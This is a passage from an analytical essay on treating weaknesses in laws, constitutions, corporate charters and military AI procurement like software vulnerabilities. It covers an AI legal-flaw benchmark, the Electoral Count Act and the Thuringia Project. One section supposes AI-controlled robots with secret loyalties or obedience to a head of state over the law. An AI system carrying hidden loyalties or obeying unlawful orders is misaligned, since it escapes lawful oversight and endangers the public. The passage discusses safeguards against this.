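Sadler and Sherburn then tested whether AI models could find flaws of this kind. Using real unknown flaws would have been dangerous, so they asked volunteer lawyers to plant some. Each lawyer chose a law from their own field and looked for a "load-bearing" clause, where a small change could have large consequences. They then altered the clause in a way that seemed to serve a sensible purpose but stopped the law from working as intended. In one of these puzzles, the lawyer slightly changed the definitions in a technical statute. The new definitions still matched the plain meaning of the words, but they legalized conduct that everyone assumed was illegal. A reader would notice this only by following the definitions through to the main provisions. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write, and the set covered fields such as telecommunications,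 food safety, privacy and citizenship.

Six models received the original law and the altered version, with instructions to review it for Australia's parliamentary drafting office, find any serious failure and explain why it mattered. OpenAI's o3, one of the six, also marked all the answers against the lawyers' own. In a check of its marking, o3 had agreed with human experts on all 25 answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10% correct. o3 got 6.7%, and the other four scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, which is larger than the score, so the ranking means very little. The results do support the conclusion that all six models were poor at this.

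In some ways the task was easier than finding a real legal zero-day. The lawyers had cut the statutes down to the relevant parts, and a model could compare the altered text with a sound original, which doesn't exist for a law that was faulty from the start. In another way it was harder, because each puzzle had only one accepted answer, and a model got no credit for finding a different but genuine flaw.

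All six models date from spring 2025, so their scores are a baseline and a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. AI models have since become much better at finding flaws in software. That skill probably carries over to legal texts to some degree, because following a definition through a long statute resembles following a variable through a program.

A programmer can often check a reported flaw by running the code, but a suspected loophole may stay uncertain until a court rules on it. A drafting office that received dozens of claimed loopholes at once would need specialist lawyers to assess each one, and they would disagree about some of them.

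### An army can repair part of its own rules

The robots in the hypothetical army described earlier follow both the law and the head of state, but no rule covers conflicts between the two. At least three bodies own part of this problem.

The developer can retrain the robots, but retraining is less dependable than a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. Repairing a vulnerability in an AI model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary work, and sometimes may not be feasible. Musser and colleagues expected that some operators would therefore keep running systems they knew to be vulnerable. A defence department facing a hostile neighbour would be strongly tempted to do so.

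The department can do a lot without asking parliament. It can require in the purchase contract that the robots obey the law over any commander, and refuse delivery until they have rejected unlawful orders in tests. It can buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, so that a fault or a secret loyalty in one system does not affect the whole force. It can decide by directive which officers command which units, when a human has to approve an order, and who keeps the records. These steps cost least before the department signs the contract, because afterwards it has to pay the developer to change a finished product or accept the product as it is.

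But none of this reliably restrains the person at the top. A directive binds the people below whoever issued it, and a minister or head of state can usually withdraw it. In Forethought's example, the head of state is the one pushing for robots that obey him. Limiting his power requires a rule he can't undo alone, which in most democracies means a statute. The legislature could make it a crime to order the removal of the safeguard, give an independent body the right to inspect the systems, and limit how much of the automated force any one person directs. Where the constitution itself makes the head of state commander-in-chief, as in the United States, lawyers would probably also dispute how far a statute may restrict command, and the courts would then become owners as well.

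Somebody also has to decide what "the law takes priority" means when a court and a president disagree about the law. Human soldiers in that position hesitate, ask each other and reach different conclusions, which makes it hard for anyone to use the whole army. Robots with identical training would all reach the same conclusion. The designers could have them stand down whenever an order's legality is in dispute, but then a politician could disarm the country during a war by starting a dispute. A defence department shouldn't settle that trade-off by itself in a technical annex to a contract.

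### A company that had to publish its own structure

Most companies can keep the details of who controls them private, but a company that sells shares to the public has to describe them. The AI developer Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company divides its votes among several groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company, hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees get shares that let them vote only on certain matters. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but their combined votes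 can never exceed 49.9%.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share carries no claim on profits and is not diluted when new stock is issued, so the founders can give away most of their wealth without losing control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

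Someone who found a weakness in this arrangement would first have to work out who could change it. The trustees can replace four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter Popular AI, reports that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The founders decide most shareholder votes, while public shareholders can complain or sell their shares.

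For years, outsiders could not tell who could change the trust itself. Lawyers who had helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it. They called this a failsafe against the trustees and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but they gave no numbers. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds and who held the votes. On 7 October 2026 a pseudonymous writer, loops, went through the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article that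 appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. Both may be right. The founders and employees are separate parties, but both are insiders, so requiring them to agree is a weaker safeguard than it would be if one were independent of the company.

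AI Lab Watch and loops acted as finders here, and did so publicly. A private report would have made little sense, since they were asking the company to reveal something. Securities law made the company describe its structure to everyone at once, without a finder's deadline. But the law requires only disclosure, and nobody has a duty to repair whatever problems readers find in the filing. Its cover carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator, has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is adequate.

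OpenAI has an owner outside the company. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, and a safety committee in the foundation can halt the release of a model. Changing those terms presumably requires the state's agreement, so the company couldn't change them alone, but it could still persuade a willing official. In June 2026 one commentator told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for changes.

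Documents also leave out much about who holds power. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. Even so, the board could not enforce its decision, and a finder could not have learned that in advance from the company's charter.

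### Who decides that a rule is a flaw?

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Musser and colleagues adopt this definition, which is easy to apply to most software. Neither Microsoft nor the recovery-software companies, for example, claimed to have wanted a way around Secure Boot.

People in software sometimes disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers, for example, rejected many of the findings from Anthropic's scan. What counts is even less clear for AI systems. Musser and colleagues point out that an image altered to fool a facial-recognition system looks like an attack, but ordinary behaviour such as wearing sunglasses may fool it too. Still, a product normally has a maker who can state what it is for.

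A constitution has no such maker. Its drafters may have disagreed, they may be long dead, and the people living under it are entitled to want something else. Many of its most dangerous provisions are also useful. Emergency powers let a government act in a flood or an invasion before parliament can meet. A veto can protect a minority from a hasty majority, but it can also block a law that nearly everyone wants. Officials need discretion because no legislature can foresee every case. The drafters included all of these so that one person or a few people could override others.

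Article 48 of the Weimar constitution was such a power. Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, used it more than a hundred times, sometimes against armed uprisings. A finder who reported it as a flaw in 1923 would have been told, reasonably, that the republic needed it to survive.

The company example raises the same disagreement. The founders' majority at Anthropic could shield the company from investors who want faster profits, but it also gives seven people a great deal of power. Someone worried about bad trustees would see the ability to overrule the trust as a failsafe, while someone worried about the founders would see it as a vulnerability. Removing that ability would leave up to five trustees whom nobody could overrule. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, already calls the reliance on the trustees a gamble on their character.

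Sometimes the responsible body has looked at the rule and accepted it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that they comply with the law. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let the plan go ahead. A private report would add nothing, because the objection is already public. The critics may well be right that the plan is dangerous, but they have to persuade voters and legislators, and they can't offer the kind of proof ESET supplied.

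A disclosure deadline is therefore inappropriate when the rule itself is in dispute. A finder who gives a software company 90 days to repair a bug is holding it to its own standard, but giving a minister 90 days to change the constitution is a political demand. Making that demand privately should worry people even if the demand is a good one.

This objection doesn't always apply, because people who disagree about whether a power should exist often agree about its limits. A finder can ask whether the rules let someone escape a limit that the power's defenders rely on. Supporters of Article 48 could point to the Reichstag's right to cancel decrees, but the president could defeat that safeguard by dissolving the Reichstag, so by their own account something was wrong. A report can name the limit and show how someone could get round it without judging whether the power should exist. Such a report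 is close to what ESET sent CERT/CC.

### Which weaknesses suit private reporting

The best candidates for coordinated disclosure are narrow mistakes that nobody defends and that one body can correct quickly. One example is a faulty definition in a bill that parliament has not yet passed, because the drafting office can change the wording in an afternoon and nobody can exploit it until the bill becomes law. Another is the missing priority rule in the contract for the robots, provided the department hasn't yet taken delivery. Companies have many such weaknesses in their internal rules, such as a permission that lets an executive approve his own access to a powerful model.

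Coordinated disclosure, as practised for software, only partly fits an unnoticed gap in a constitution already in force. There is a secret to protect, and AI may shorten the time before somebody else finds it. But the finder has to tell several part-owners, some of whom may prefer to keep the gap. The repair may take them years, and they will have to do much of the work in public.

Private reporting is poorly suited to powers that are already known or choices that were made deliberately. Anyone can read about a president's veto or the voting rights of Anthropic's founders, so an embargo would protect nothing. The same is true of the loss of soldiers who could refuse an order. People who think these arrangements are dangerous should say so publicly from the start.

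A single case can need both approaches. If a tester finds that a robot already in service obeys certain unlawful orders, the tester should report the details privately to the developer and the department, because anyone who learned them could use them. Parliament should decide who may command such robots, and the tester can raise that question there without mentioning that robot.

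## How long does it take to repair an institution?

Congress took 722 days to repair the Electoral Count Act after Donald Trump's lawyers tried to get around it on 6 January 2021. That is about sixteen times CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline and eight times Project Zero's 90-day deadline. This was still quick for legislation. Scholars had been describing the law's defects for about twenty years before Congress acted, and reform became urgent only after the attack on the Capitol.

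The law was the Electoral Count Act of 1887. The record of its weakness is unusually full and includes the scholars' warnings, the private memos of the people who wanted to exploit that weakness, and the repair.

### What was wrong with the Electoral Count Act

Americans choose their president through electors appointed by each state. The electors vote in December, and Congress meets on 6 January to count their votes, with the vice president presiding. Under the constitution's Twelfth Amendment, the vice president opens the envelopes, "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment doesn't specify who counts them or who settles disputes. Bruce Ackerman and David Fontana wrote in 2004 that this leaves the vice president's further powers "hidden in the passive voice". John Eastman, one of Trump's lawyers, later quoted the line in his own defence in the Claremont Review of Books.

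The gap caused a crisis after the election of 1876, when several states sent rival returns. Congress set up a one-off commission to decide the winner and then argued for ten years over a permanent rule, as Land and Schultz (2016) recount in *On the Unenforceability of the Electoral Count Act*. Derek Muller, a law professor, told the Senate in 2022 that Congress had failed to agree in time for the elections of 1880 and 1884. He cited a 1961 article by Kinvin Wroth, who thought an easing of partisan pressure had made the compromise of 1887 possible.

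In 1888, the political scientist John Burgess called the compromise almost unintelligible. Siegel (2004), in *The Conscientious Congressman's Guide to the Electoral Count Act of 1887*, tried to work out what it meant. According to Ursini's library guide to the article, Siegel complained that central provisions seemed to contradict each other and that one sentence was 275 words long.

The most important ambiguity was what Congress had to do if a state sent two sets of votes and the House and Senate disagreed about which to accept. A 2004 legal analysis concluded that Congress would have to count the set the governor had certified, while a 2001 report by Congress's research service read the law as requiring it to count neither. Edward Foley, an election-law scholar, called this the system's Achilles heel in a news story that Hot Air reposted as *Old law could leave 2020 presidential race in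 stalemate* (2020).

Other scholars doubted that the Act bound Congress at all. Kesavan argued in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?* (2002) that it was invalid. He drafted the article in the autumn of 1999, a year before the disputed election between George W. Bush and Al Gore drew attention to the subject. Laurence Tribe of Harvard wrote in 2001 that the Constitution does not let one Congress dictate how a later one carries out a constitutional duty. Land and Schultz reached a similar conclusion in 2016.

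*Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election* (Foley, 2020) was the closest thing to a vulnerability report. Foley showed how ordinary vote-counting in Pennsylvania or Arizona could produce a dispute that reached Congress, because ballots counted late tend to favour Democrats. In his worst case, the armed forces were still unsure on inauguration day who their commander-in-chief was. He named the section of the Electoral Count Act that Congress should amend, but Congress didn't amend it before the election.

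### Who used the scholarship in 2020 and 2021

Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer working for the Trump campaign in Wisconsin, did cite this literature. On 18 November, he argued in *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes* (Chesebro, 2020) that courts had until 6 January to settle a recount. In a footnote, he added that the Act might not bind Congress, and cited Kesavan, Land and Schultz, and Tribe.

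Chesebro went much further in his next memo, *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (2020), which proposed that Trump's electors in six contested states meet and vote even though the official results favoured Joe Biden. Vice President Mike Pence could then claim that he alone had the power to count the electoral votes, and treat anything in the Act to the contrary as unconstitutional. Chesebro conceded that the Supreme Court would probably disagree, but thought the attempt would win time and attention. The only academic article he cited was Tribe's.

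Tribe, who had taught Chesebro, objected to being used this way. According to Above the Law's *New Trump Coup Memo Just Dropped* (2023), he replied that he had never held the view Chesebro attributed to him.

Eastman's two-page *January 6 scenario* and the six-page version both rely on Tribe by name, and neither cites a law review article. To support a point about arithmetic, the longer memo links to an online article that argues against the kind of plan Eastman was writing. The article's title denies that Republicans could throw the election into the House.

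Eastman's emails show that he had read more than he cited. In October 2020 Bruce Colbert, who ran a property owners' association in California, was drafting a letter to Trump about the legal problems Foley had raised. Colbert expected Democrats to disrupt the count and wanted the president to be ready. Eastman replied on 3 December that he had finished Foley's article and found it interesting (Colbert 2020, *New Recommendations for Letter to President Trump*). A month later, while trying to persuade Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, he attached a file whose name matches the citation of Foley's article (Eastman 2021, *Here's the key article discussing the VP's 12th Amendment authority*). So Eastman was using an article written to get the law repaired as support for exploiting it.

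Talking Points Memo's *The Ideas Man* reports that Chesebro told Michigan prosecutors he had to send Eastman basic articles that Eastman had apparently never looked at. In the three days before 6 January, Chesebro sent several to Eastman and to Boris Epshteyn, a Trump adviser.

Pence's side knew the literature too. When Jacob asked Eastman for reading material on 4 January, he said he had already read several pieces by Tribe (Jacob 2021, *Written materials*). He also knew Ackerman's work on how John Adams and Thomas Jefferson had counted votes in their own elections. In the January 6 Select Committee's *Deposition of Greg Jacob* (2022), he described getting Eastman to concede that neither case was a precedent, since nobody had raised a dispute during either count. In *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (2021), Jacob then listed the provisions of the Act that the plan would break and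 advised Pence that he would probably lose in court, and Pence refused to go along.

The scholarship seems to have made the plan respectable more than it inspired it. Chesebro wanted to delay the count and looked for professors who would make delay sound normal. He exaggerated when he assured his colleagues on 1 January that there was "strong scholarly consensus" that the Act couldn't bind the Senate (Chesebro (2021), in *Filibuster talking points*).

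The Act's bad drafting also deserves only part of the blame. Foley pointed out on Election Law Blog that Eastman wanted Pence to bypass the Act altogether, so clearer wording alone might not have stopped him. But Trump's allies did use one weakness in the Act as written. It let one senator and one representative together make both houses stop and debate a state's votes, and on 6 January Trump's allies did this for Arizona and then for Pennsylvania.

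### What the reform of 2022 changed

The repair started slowly. On 13 January 2022, a year after the attack, the Committee on House Administration released a staff report on the Act after a months-long review. Senators introduced a bill that July. By the autumn it had 39 cosponsors, including the leaders of both parties, and had passed the Senate Rules Committee by 14 votes to 1, according to *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2022), from Senator Collins's office. The full Senate approved it on 22 December as part of a large spending package, as Democracy Docket's *U.S. Senate Passes Electoral Count Reform Act* reports, and it became law a week later. Even with this support, the bill took 162 days from introduction to signature.

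| Point | Under the 1887 Act | Since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | Opens the certificates and presides; no explicit statement that the role stops there | Purely ceremonial role, with no power to settle disputes |
| Objections | One member of each house can force a debate | One fifth of each house must sign |
| Rival sets of votes | Two plausible readings if the houses disagree | One conclusive set, normally the one the governor certifies, subject to the courts |
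| "Failed" elections | A state legislature can appoint electors after election day | Provision gone; states must follow rules they made before election day |
| Lawsuits | No special procedure | Fast-track review in federal court |

The fourth point closed a loophole in the provision on failed elections, which Eastman's longer memo had quoted as authority for state legislatures to replace electors in January.

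Scholars played a large part in the repair. Muller testified on the bill and cited Wroth's article and a 2016 book by Foley. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, presented the Senate Rules Committee with principles agreed on by a group of lawyers working under the American Law Institute, and noted wide agreement that the Act was flawed. When the House staff report appeared, an election-law scholar wrote on Election Law Blog that it endorsed many positions he and other experts had taken. A Cato Institute paper on Congress's role in the count cited Kesavan and Siegel. Statutes don't cite sources, so nobody can trace each clause to an article.

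Sunstein (2023), in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"*, calls the reform a phenomenal achievement, but only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could completely settle who judges disputed electoral votes. *Who Counts?* argues that the best reading of the constitution makes the vice president the only federal judge in certain kinds of dispute over those votes. Most scholars disagree, but if that reading were right, Congress could not overrule it by ordinary law.

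### Four years, 584 days and 100 days

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It publishes its recommendations and checks four years later how many the agencies have carried out. In recent years, the agencies had carried out between 70% and 77% of them by then. GAO allows four years because recommendations still open at that point are rarely carried out later.

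These repairs are easier than fixing the Electoral Count Act. An agency can make most of them itself, such as keeping better records or checking payments, and few threaten anyone's power. Even so, about a quarter remain undone after four years, while software owners rarely missed Project Zero's deadline.

Constitutional amendments take longer to start than other repairs, but once under way they aren't always slower. Congress proposed the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which covers what happens when a president dies or can't do the job, on 6 July 1965, and the states completed ratification 584 days later, on 10 February 1967. The defect had been evident since at least 1881, when James Garfield lay dying for eleven weeks and no one knew who could lawfully take over. The same thing happened in 1919, when a stroke disabled Woodrow Wilson. Serious work on the final text began only after John F. Kennedy's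 assassination in November 1963.

The fastest US constitutional amendment so far, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days to ratify in 1971, too long for a 90-day disclosure deadline. It took that long even though states had an immediate reason to hurry, since a Supreme Court ruling had just left many of them facing separate voter rolls for federal and state elections.

### A gap that has been public since 1999

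The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, provides that no person "shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Most people take this to mean that nobody can serve a third term. In a 1999 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant argued that it bars only a third election. On their reading, a twice-elected president might still return to office, for example by becoming vice president and succeeding a president who died or resigned.

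The wording supported the narrower reading. The House of Representatives first passed a version that barred people from serving, and the Senate replaced it with one that barred them from being elected. Congress therefore chose the narrower language after considering a broader version.

The main reply rests on the last sentence of the Twelfth Amendment, which bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from being vice president. If a twice-elected president is ineligible, that person cannot return to office through the vice presidency. Peabody and Gant answered that the sentence dates from 1804 and refers to the qualifications for holding office, such as age and citizenship, whereas the Twenty-Second Amendment limits only elections. The same dispute arises for other officials in the line of succession, because the succession statute also requires them to be "eligible".

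Critics can also appeal to the amendment's purpose. The country adopted it after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections, and it would be odd to forbid a third victory while allowing a third term by arrangement with a running mate. A court would probably give that argument great weight, but the text makes the outcome uncertain, and no court has ruled on the question.

The question predates the article. At a press conference in 1960, a reporter asked Dwight Eisenhower about the vice presidency, and he said he didn't know whether he could run for it. The question became a practical concern in March 2025, when Donald Trump told NBC that there were ways he could serve a third term. He later said he wouldn't take the vice-presidential route.

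Twenty-seven years after Peabody and Gant published, the gap is still there. Publication put little pressure on Congress because, for most of that time, no one in office looked likely to use the gap. An amendment also needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Now that a sitting president has an obvious interest in whether the gap can be used, his supporters would treat any repair as an attack on him. The courts are also unlikely to rule before somebody tries to use it.

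### Faster repairs that don't need a statute

Legislation is among the slowest kinds of repair. Many weaknesses in armies, agencies and companies can be repaired without new laws, as can parts of some constitutional weaknesses. The table lists the main kinds of repair roughly in order of speed.

| Repair | How soon it can take effect | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Days | The same managers, just as quickly |
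| Agency directive | A day to several months | Whoever issued it, or a successor |
| Rule of procedure | A day, once a majority agrees | A later majority; some rules lapse by themselves |
| Procurement terms | At signing for a new contract; months or years for an old one | Buyer and supplier together, or the buyer in the next contract |
| Court ruling | Days to years after someone sues | A higher court or a later ruling; on constitutional questions, otherwise only an amendment |
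| Statute | Months to years | Another statute, or a court that strikes it down |
| Constitutional amendment | Months to decades | Another amendment |

The order is only approximate. An agency that has to consult the public before it changes a formal regulation may need longer than a legislature acting in a crisis. But agencies can move quickly when they have the authority. On 13 December 2020, the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal departments to disconnect compromised SolarWinds software by noon the next day.

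Repairs that are quick to make are usually quick to undo. Courts are an exception because they can act fast and still produce something durable, although a finder can't control how long they take. The Supreme Court decided whether Colorado could keep Trump off its ballot 76 days after the state's court had removed him. A federal judge rejected arguments like Eastman's on 4 January 2021, in a suit that began only in December, so Jacob could tell Pence about the ruling the next day.

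A fast repair is less useful if the person it restrains can undo it, as a minister can withdraw a directive. A procurement clause is harder to remove because the supplier has to agree, though a supplier that wants the next contract might agree readily.

Congress long relied on a weak repair to the Electoral Count Act. Before each count, both houses passed a resolution adopting the Act's rules afresh. This partly answered the claim that a law of 1887 couldn't bind Congress, because the current Congress had now bound itself. Chesebro saw that the resolution defeated his plan to have senators talk past the Act's two-hour limit on debate. In his email of 1 January 2021, he suggested that a senator hold it up on 3 January. Nobody did, and both houses adopted it. The safeguard worked, but Congress had to renew it every four years, and each renewal was a chance to block it.

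A quick repair can also serve as a workaround until a slower one is ready. A defence department could immediately suspend delivery of a faulty system, then renegotiate the contract while the legislature prepared a statute. Only the suspension would fit within 90 days, and a finder who treated it as the whole repair would close the report too early.

### Why reform comes in windows

How long it takes to pass a statute depends less on drafting than on when politicians are willing to pass it. A crisis can make them willing by making a technical defect visible to voters, as Kennedy's assassination did with the rules for presidential succession and the attack on the Capitol did with those for counting electoral votes.

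A crisis alone doesn't guarantee a quick repair, though. The dispute of 1876 was at least as serious as that of 2021, yet Congress took ten years to fix the rules because each party could guess which rule would help it in the next close election. By early 2022, that was much harder to guess. Democrats remembered what Trump had asked of Pence, while Republicans knew that Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the count in January 2025. *If Republicans Want to Reform the Electoral Count Act* (Ford, 2022) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which argued that rewriting the Act would give neither party an advantage.

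A country can sometimes reform an institution without first suffering a disaster at home, because nobody yet knows whom the reform will help. Forethought's case for early safeguards relies on the same uncertainty. For example, Germany's parliament wrote protections for its constitutional court into the constitution in December 2024, two months before an election. The Twenty-second Amendment is so hard to fix at present because everybody knows whose chances a repair would affect.

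A fixed disclosure deadline does not suit the pace of institutional repair. A finder who privately reported the Electoral Count Act's defects in 2005 and allowed 90 days would almost certainly have published a weakness that was still unrepaired. Ninety days would also have been too short in 2022, even though Congress was willing to act by then and experts had largely agreed on the repair. Some technical repairs, such as replacing old encryption across thousands of organisations, are just as slow because the work itself takes years, whereas a legislature may do nothing for twenty years and then complete a repair in six months.

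The date when someone could next exploit a weakness is often a better guide. The Electoral Count Act's defects mattered on only one day every four years, when Congress counted the electoral votes. Someone who found them in January 2019 could have given Congress almost two years to fix them without adding any risk, and could have told every member the exact deadline. A weakness in emergency powers has no such safe period, because a president may be able to declare an emergency at any time.

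## What happened when researchers published the weak points of a German state's constitution?

The rules of Thuringia's state parliament had a weakness that could be exploited at a predictable time. A newly elected parliament has to meet within 30 days, and its oldest member chairs the first session, which begins with the election of a speaker. In April 2024, researchers warned that a chairman acting for his party could misuse his few hours in the chair, and they published a draft rule to prevent it. The parliament didn't adopt the rule in time. On 26 September 2024, the oldest member, who belonged to the party that most worried the researchers, refused to let the other members vote.

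Thuringia is a state of about two million people in eastern Germany. Researchers at Verfassungsblog, a Berlin website on constitutional law, ran the Thuringia Project, which is probably the closest precedent for a vulnerability search on a constitution. They were finders in much the same sense as ESET's researchers. But they worked without an embargo, and the parliament that had to fix the weaknesses included the party they expected to exploit them.

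### How the project searched

The idea for the project dates from early summer 2023, when the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, was rising in the polls and elections in three eastern states were a little over a year away. Zillessen (2025), in *Die vorbereitete Demokratie*, recalls that the team wanted to know how easily any authoritarian-populist party could misuse a German state's institutions to gain and keep power, and did not want to run a project about the AfD. The team used "authoritarian-populist" for parties that set a "true people" against corrupt elites to discredit and replace pluralist democracy. It took strategies from Hungary, Poland, Turkey and the United States and asked what would happen if someone tried them in Thuringia.

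It chose a single state so that it could go into detail, and chose Thuringia because politics there was unusually unstable. The governing parties had no majority. In February 2020, the AfD had also used the secret ballot for state premier to put up its own candidate and then vote for a liberal, who won by one vote and resigned three days later.

According to Verfassungsblog's *Das Thüringen-Projekt* (2025), the team held 140 conversations with people in politics, public administration, the courts, universities, culture and civil society. It used these conversations and its own legal analysis to write scenarios, legally and politically plausible accounts of how a party might use a particular power. It then went back to experts to check whether each scenario could really happen. In some scenarios, the party was in opposition but had the most seats, or more than a third of them. In others, it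 controlled a ministry or the premier's office.

The conversations also served as a kind of private notice. Maximilian Steinbeis, who founded Verfassungsblog and led the project, told the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Resilience of democracy* (2025) that the team wanted officials and judges to ask themselves "what if" questions, which lawyers don't normally ask. A court administrator who has thought about what to do if a government ignores a ruling is better prepared, whether or not the law changes.

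The project cost €708,080 over eighteen months, about three-quarters of it for staff. The team had no time for ordinary grant applications before the election, so foundations paid most of the cost and more than 2,000 people contributed through crowdfunding.

### Seven repairs, with the wording supplied

In April 2024 the team presented its proposals in the Thuringian parliament. In *Rechtsstaatliche Resilienz in Thüringen stärken*, Beck, Jaschinski and colleagues (2024) described seven areas where they thought the legislature could close a gap fairly easily.

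| Field | Weakness | Proposed repair | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State constitutional court | Electing judges takes two-thirds of parliament, so a party with more than a third of the seats can block it | A fallback procedure with a lower majority; clearer rules on judges staying in office | Constitution and statute |
| Broadcasting treaties | The premier can cancel them alone | Require parliament's consent | Constitution |
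| Speaker of parliament | Unclear who may nominate once the largest group's candidate has failed | State that others may nominate; add a run-off | Rules of procedure |
| Agency for civic education | The government can abolish it by order | Establish it by statute | Statute |
| Heads of police and domestic intelligence, director of parliament | Politicians can replace them without giving reasons | Take the posts off the list of political appointments | Statute |
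| Consultative referendums | Unclear whether a government may hold them to put pressure on parliament | Rule them out | Constitution |
| Election of the premier | Secret ballot; unclear what "most votes" means in a third round | Open ballot; define the phrase | Constitution |

For every field the paper supplied draft wording, so the parliament received each weakness together with something like a patch.

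Four of the seven repairs needed a change to the constitution, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the members. Parties other than the AfD had won 68 of the 90 seats in 2019, eight more than they needed. In November 2023, Heußner, Pautsch and Steinbeis (2023) warned in *When Björn Höcke Consults His People* that these parties would probably lose their two-thirds majority at the next election. From September 2024 the AfD held 32 of 88 seats, which left the other parties three short.

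The rule on nominating a speaker was the easiest to fix, since a simple majority can change the rules of procedure in a day. The parliament had 162 days between the paper's publication and the next parliament's first session. The reform of the US Electoral Count Act also took 162 days from its introduction in the Senate to the president's signature. A majority for the change in Thuringia formed only when it was too late to make it in advance.

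### Scenarios instead of a manual

The team worried that it might be writing a playbook for the people it was warning about, so it decided to publish scenarios that illustrated how a strategy works rather than a detailed manual that would save an attacker the work of planning. Such scenarios show an official or a journalist what an abuse would look like and who could object to it. They differ from a manual in degree, though, and the April paper had to name particular articles and sentences because a parliament can't amend a rule without knowing which rule is at fault.

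The team carried out the rest of the project publicly. In July 2023 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on it under a headline that translates roughly as "Let's pretend we're Nazis". By the end of 2024 the team had produced 99 blog posts, a book, a podcast and a play about a populist premier, and had held 193 events.

The team also says that most of the weaknesses it found can't be removed by changing laws. If a government disregards a constitutional court, parliament can pass another law requiring it to obey, but the government may ignore that law too. Steinbeis told the Robert Bosch Stiftung that law can't enforce respect for law by legal means. If the team had waited for such weaknesses to be repaired before publishing them, it would never have published them.

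Preparation can help, and that requires telling people about the weak points. The team held 67 workshops, where it worked through cases with judges, prosecutors, head teachers, teachers and journalists. The team also helped start Gegenrechtsschutz, a legal-aid project for people affected by abuses of this kind, since courts can act only if somebody sues. In software terms, most of this work was training for the deployers, and patches were a small part.

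The interviewer asked Steinbeis whether he saw himself as a white-hat hacker, someone who looks for flaws to get them fixed. He thought the comparison was partly true but misleading, because finding the flaws takes no special skill. The points of attack are "often relatively obvious" to anyone who treats institutions purely as tools for getting power.

### The session of 26 September 2024

Under the parliament's rules, the largest group nominates the speaker, and after the election of 1 September that was the AfD. *Was wäre, wenn?* (Zillessen 2024) had already described the problem this would cause. The other members could refuse to elect an AfD speaker, and the Federal Constitutional Court had confirmed that nobody could make them, but the parliament still had to elect someone. If it rejected the AfD's candidate, the chairman would have a lot of influence over what happened next, because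 he interprets the rules until there is a speaker.

Jürgen Treutler of the AfD chaired the session. Six days earlier, Verfassungsblog (2024) wrote in an editorial that it was well known the meeting was likely to take a dramatic turn.

The conservative CDU and the BSW, a small party with left-wing economic and conservative social views, wanted the members to vote first on a rule change letting every group nominate a candidate for speaker. Treutler refused to hold the vote. After hours of interruptions the session broke up, and the CDU went to the state's constitutional court. The next day the court ordered Treutler to let the members vote. On 28 September they changed the rule and elected the CDU's Thadäus König as speaker, as taz reported.

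Steinbeis writes that the team watched its own scenario come true almost exactly. The April paper had correctly predicted the office, the motive and the method. It had warned that after two failed ballots, the chairman might insist that only the largest group could go on nominating. The clash instead came before any ballot, over whether the parliament could change its rules at all.

He also thinks the parliament would have avoided the spectacle if it had changed its rules in time. He is probably right, though a chairman willing to ignore a majority in the room might also have misread a clearer rule. In that case, the court's decision would have been even easier.

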